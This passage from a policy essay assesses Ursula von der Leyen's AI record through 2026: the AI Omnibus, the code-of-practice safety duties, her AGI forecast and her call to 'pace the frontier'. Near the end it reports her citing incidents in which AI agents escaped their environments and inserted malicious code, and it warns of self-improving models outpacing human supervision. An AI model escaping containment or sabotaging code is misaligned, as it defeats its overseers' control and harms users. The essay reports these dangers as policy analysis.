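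Many of these groups blamed lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the equivalent of 890 full-time digital-industry lobbyists in Brussels, more than there are members of the European Parliament. This shows that the industry had far better access than its critics, but not which amendments it obtained. The delay clearly matches what companies had asked for. It is less obvious that the biggest technology companies benefit from the AI Office's larger role, since it will supervise them, but they may still prefer one regulator in Brussels to 27 national ones.

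### Did the Commission's defence hold up?

The Commission was wrong to say that its proposal would not change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights. It argued that the proposal altered neither "the scope of the regulated AI systems" nor the substantive requirements for them. This is mostly accurate about the requirements, which a high-risk hiring tool, for example, will still have to meet once the rules start. But the proposal weakened people's protection by delaying the rules and making it harder to detect firms that evade them.

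The Commission's argument about readiness was stronger. The standards were late, and many member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Leufer called the missing standards an "excuse", which seems unfair given how much companies were relying on them. But the Commission was responsible for some of the delay. It had until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, but it released only a draft, on which it took comments until 23 June (datalawgy, 2026, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). Under its own proposal, such delays could have postponed the rules further, up to the backstop dates.

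Relief for small firms justifies only some of the amendments. The Omnibus gives simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized under EU rules. Few rights groups would have strongly opposed that. But the delay, the looser literacy duty and the removal of the register would have applied to companies of every size. The Commission could have helped small firms without offering the same concessions to the largest ones.

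The Commission projected that the whole package would save about €5 billion by 2029. It estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million from the AI Omnibus alone, roughly 6% to 9% of that total. Both figures count savings for businesses and public administrations but don't account for any harm to people who lose protection. The €5 billion figure is little evidence of the AI amendments' value, though they may still be worth making.

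Some of the weakening came from Parliament and the Council, which made two changes that the Commission had not proposed. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for purposes such as convenience or improving performance does not make a product high-risk unless its failure would endanger health or safety. They also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Both changes are arguably closer to a real cut in the Act's scope than most of what the Commission had proposed, although the machinery change will reduce protection only slightly if the new requirements are as strict as the old ones.

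## Did she raise extinction risk and then set it aside?

Safety advocates worry more about the most capable models than about hiring software. They accuse von der Leyen of turning her attention to competitiveness after telling the European Parliament in 2023 that extinction from AI was a real threat. Other critics say almost the opposite, that she too readily believes AI companies about how powerful their products will become.

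### Who makes the charge

Bram Vranken, a campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, came close to accusing von der Leyen of raising extinction risk and then setting it aside. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he found it ironic that she stressed guardrails when her Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook". His complaint is about lobbying and the AI Omnibus, and he does not mention extinction. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, criticizes Brussels in general. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the February 2025 Paris summit a "missed opportunity", but France hosted it and he did not single her out. None of the three makes the full accusation, which depends on comparing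 her speeches over several years.

Her later statements give some support to the claim that she raised extinction risk and then set it aside. Her July 2024 programme for a second term credited the AI Act with making AI safer and said the EU should now concentrate on leading in AI innovation. Her Paris speech was mostly about investment. In her 2025 State of the Union address, she called European AI "essential to Europe's future independence". None of these mentioned extinction.

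Some change of emphasis was natural after the AI Act passed, because the remaining work was mostly technical and fell to the AI Office. Checking whether the safety measures she asked for now exist is a fairer test than counting her mentions of extinction.

### What became of the 2023 promises

Most of them exist in Europe, but the international versions are much weaker:

| What she called for in 2023 | In the EU by late 2026 | Internationally by late 2026 |
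|---|---|---|
| An AI Office | Opened in 2024; has had the power to fine developers since August 2026 | Cooperates with other countries' AI safety institutes |
| Independent scientists to assess risks | A panel of 60 experts advises the AI Office | A UN scientific panel, created in 2025 |
| Standards for testing safety | A legal duty to test, with methods in the code of practice | No binding standard |
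| Incident reporting | A legal duty, with deadlines in the code of practice | No binding system |
| Alerts about dangerous models | The EU panel can alert the AI Office | No binding system |

The EU panel started late, but its leaders take extreme risks seriously. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names its chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has spent much of his career on existential risk. The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, comes from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit.

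Von der Leyen could not create the international measures alone, and the US government opposes them, but the Commission has kept asking for them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Technology Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking a global agreement despite American resistance. The EU also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety, but three years after Bletchley that body has not been created.

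### The safety duties in the code of practice

The AI Act states the duties for models with systemic risk in a few lines, and the safety and security chapter of the code of practice turns them into a procedure. A developer first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will measure dangerous capabilities and what level of risk it will accept. It must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
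- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer then tests each model, estimates the risks and compares them with the limits in its framework. If the risks exceed those limits, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision to release the model. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, but the developer can skip this step if it has already shown a similar model to be safe or cannot find a qualified evaluator.

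The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the model, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, for example to someone's health.

These duties are the best evidence against the charge, because loss of control is the route to extinction that most worries the scientists who signed the 2023 statement. The AI Omnibus did not loosen them in any important way. Its delays apply to other parts of the Act, and it gave the AI Office more power. But the code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny. The duties therefore depend heavily on the judgment of companies that are competing with one another, and on regulators' willingness to overrule them.

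Scientists have pressed von der Leyen and her Commission on both points. In 2025 a group of experts wrote to her defending the code, which parts of the industry wanted to weaken. The version the Commission published that July had a full safety chapter, the only part that Elon Musk's xAI signed. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups that drafted the code, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell signed a letter asking the Commission to use its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk. Their request makes sense only if the law is strong enough to be worth enforcing. It fits a narrower criticism of von der Leyen, that she helped create these powers and may not use them.

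### Does she believe the AI companies too readily?

In May 2025, at a conference on the EU budget, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She said the Commission now expected this "next year". She used the forecast as an example of how fast things change, to argue that a seven-year budget needs to be flexible.

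In November 2025, 73 scientists published a letter asking her to retract the statement, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They objected to her evidence as well as her conclusion. Asked for the basis of the claim, the Commission had cited statements by Amodei, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. All three ran companies that stood to gain when investors and governments expected rapid progress, and the signatories regarded such predictions as marketing.

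Her forecast turned out to be right. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The next month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science, which Lance Fortnow discussed in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

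Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answers, but AI has also progressed on messier questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a contest to forecast real-world events in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie. The prediction that AI would "approach" human reasoning in 2026 was, if anything, cautious.

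The scientists still had a point about method, because a company head's prediction is weak evidence by itself and the Commission could have consulted independent researchers, as von der Leyen had recommended at Bletchley. But the scientists' demand for a retraction now looks mistaken, since she would have withdrawn a correct warning a few weeks before the year it described.

AlgorithmWatch, a German group that campaigns on automated decisions, argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI already does to people. Critics who agree would presumably have welcomed von der Leyen setting extinction aside. Politicians have limited attention, so the worry is reasonable, but her record gives it little support. In 2025, when she was saying little about extinction in her main speeches, the Commission put competitiveness ahead of rights groups' concerns by withdrawing the liability directive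 and proposing the AI Omnibus.

### The call to "pace the frontier"

Von der Leyen returned to the most serious risks in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, warning that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". She pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their environments and inserted malicious code, and spoke of growing danger from models that improve themselves. According to Soares and Jahangir, she told members that the heads of the most advanced companies were saying "it is time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She presumably meant AI that helps build more capable versions of itself, which could make progress too fast for people to supervise. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said.

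According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), she then said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She gave no date and named no companies. She also promised to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and other partners on evaluating models, verification, early warning and AI security. In the same speech, with Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, in the chamber, she proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member. The list of joint work closely resembles the one she gave at Bletchley in 2023, which shows how much of the international work remained undone.

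Amodei had introduced the phrase "pace the frontier" four days earlier, in an essay on 12 September, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address* (Stanciuc, 2026). He urged rival companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly and to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. He also wanted them to seek an exemption from US antitrust law, since competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking it. Altman and Musk supported him the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that competition already gives companies a reason to build safely.

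Von der Leyen could help with the antitrust problem. EU competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to limit technical development, and the Commission enforces it. The Commission could tell the companies which kinds of safety agreement it would accept. It could also use the AI Office to check whether they were keeping their promises, at least for models they sell in Europe.

She was still optimistic about AI. The European Commission's summary of the address, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), quotes her as saying that AI could benefit humanity "if we get it right", and that Europe would never unlock its possibilities without addressing the risks. In *State of the Union 2026 Address* (2026), von der Leyen still called the economy her "number one priority". But she no longer presented leadership in building the most advanced models as necessary, saying that Europe did not need to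 develop the frontier technology to draw the greatest value from it. A slowdown is easier for her to support than for an American president because Europe has few frontier developers to hold back.

### How critics received the speech

Uuk welcomed von der Leyen's tone, telling Soares and Jahangir that she had been "unusually direct" about the risks from advanced models, including autonomous agents and self-improving systems. But he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan in case nobody could show that a system would remain under human control. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, but von der Leyen did not say what evidence would lead the Commission to do so.

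Cori Crider, who directs the Future of Tech Institute, disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Von der Leyen's speech does rely heavily on the companies, as her forecast had the year before. Their call to slow down is somewhat more credible than a boast about progress, because slowing down could reduce the companies' sales. But a joint slowdown might also protect today's leaders from newer rivals. The incidents von der Leyen cited support her position better, because they do not require trusting anyone's predictions.

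Members of the European Parliament gave the plan a mixed response. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed out that most of the leading developers are outside Europe. The AI Act binds foreign developers that sell in the EU, but it does much less to regulate models that a company keeps for its own research. Self-improvement, the danger that von der Leyen stressed most, is most likely to begin with such models.

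Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, saw the invitation as a sign that Europe wanted to help govern frontier AI. She cautioned that Europe would need enough technical expertise of its own, including the ability to evaluate the systems.

### What happened by December 2026

It is unclear whether the meeting with the AI companies has taken place. The EU's national leaders discussed AI in depth for the first time, at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November. Geoffrey Hinton, who had signed the extinction statement, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, were the two outside speakers. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the agenda as "competitiveness first".

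The results matched that description. The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Von der Leyen said that Europe was planning seven AI gigafactories, up from the four she had announced in Paris, and expected to mobilise about €30 billion for them. She said Europe's wider technological independence would need €500 billion or more in investment, and promised a financing proposal. On safety, António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation and said the EU would return to AI governance in February 2027. That is slow for a problem von der Leyen had presented as urgent two months earlier, although the leaders share responsibility for the timetable.

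Enforcement has moved a little further. Uuk reported on 24 November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. That month the AI Office also briefed the Act's advisory forum on new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, so it is at least watching for the self-improvement von der Leyen warned about. But asking questions is the mildest use of the Commission's powers, and critics, including one of von der Leyen's allies, had already faulted the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk. In November, civil-society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.
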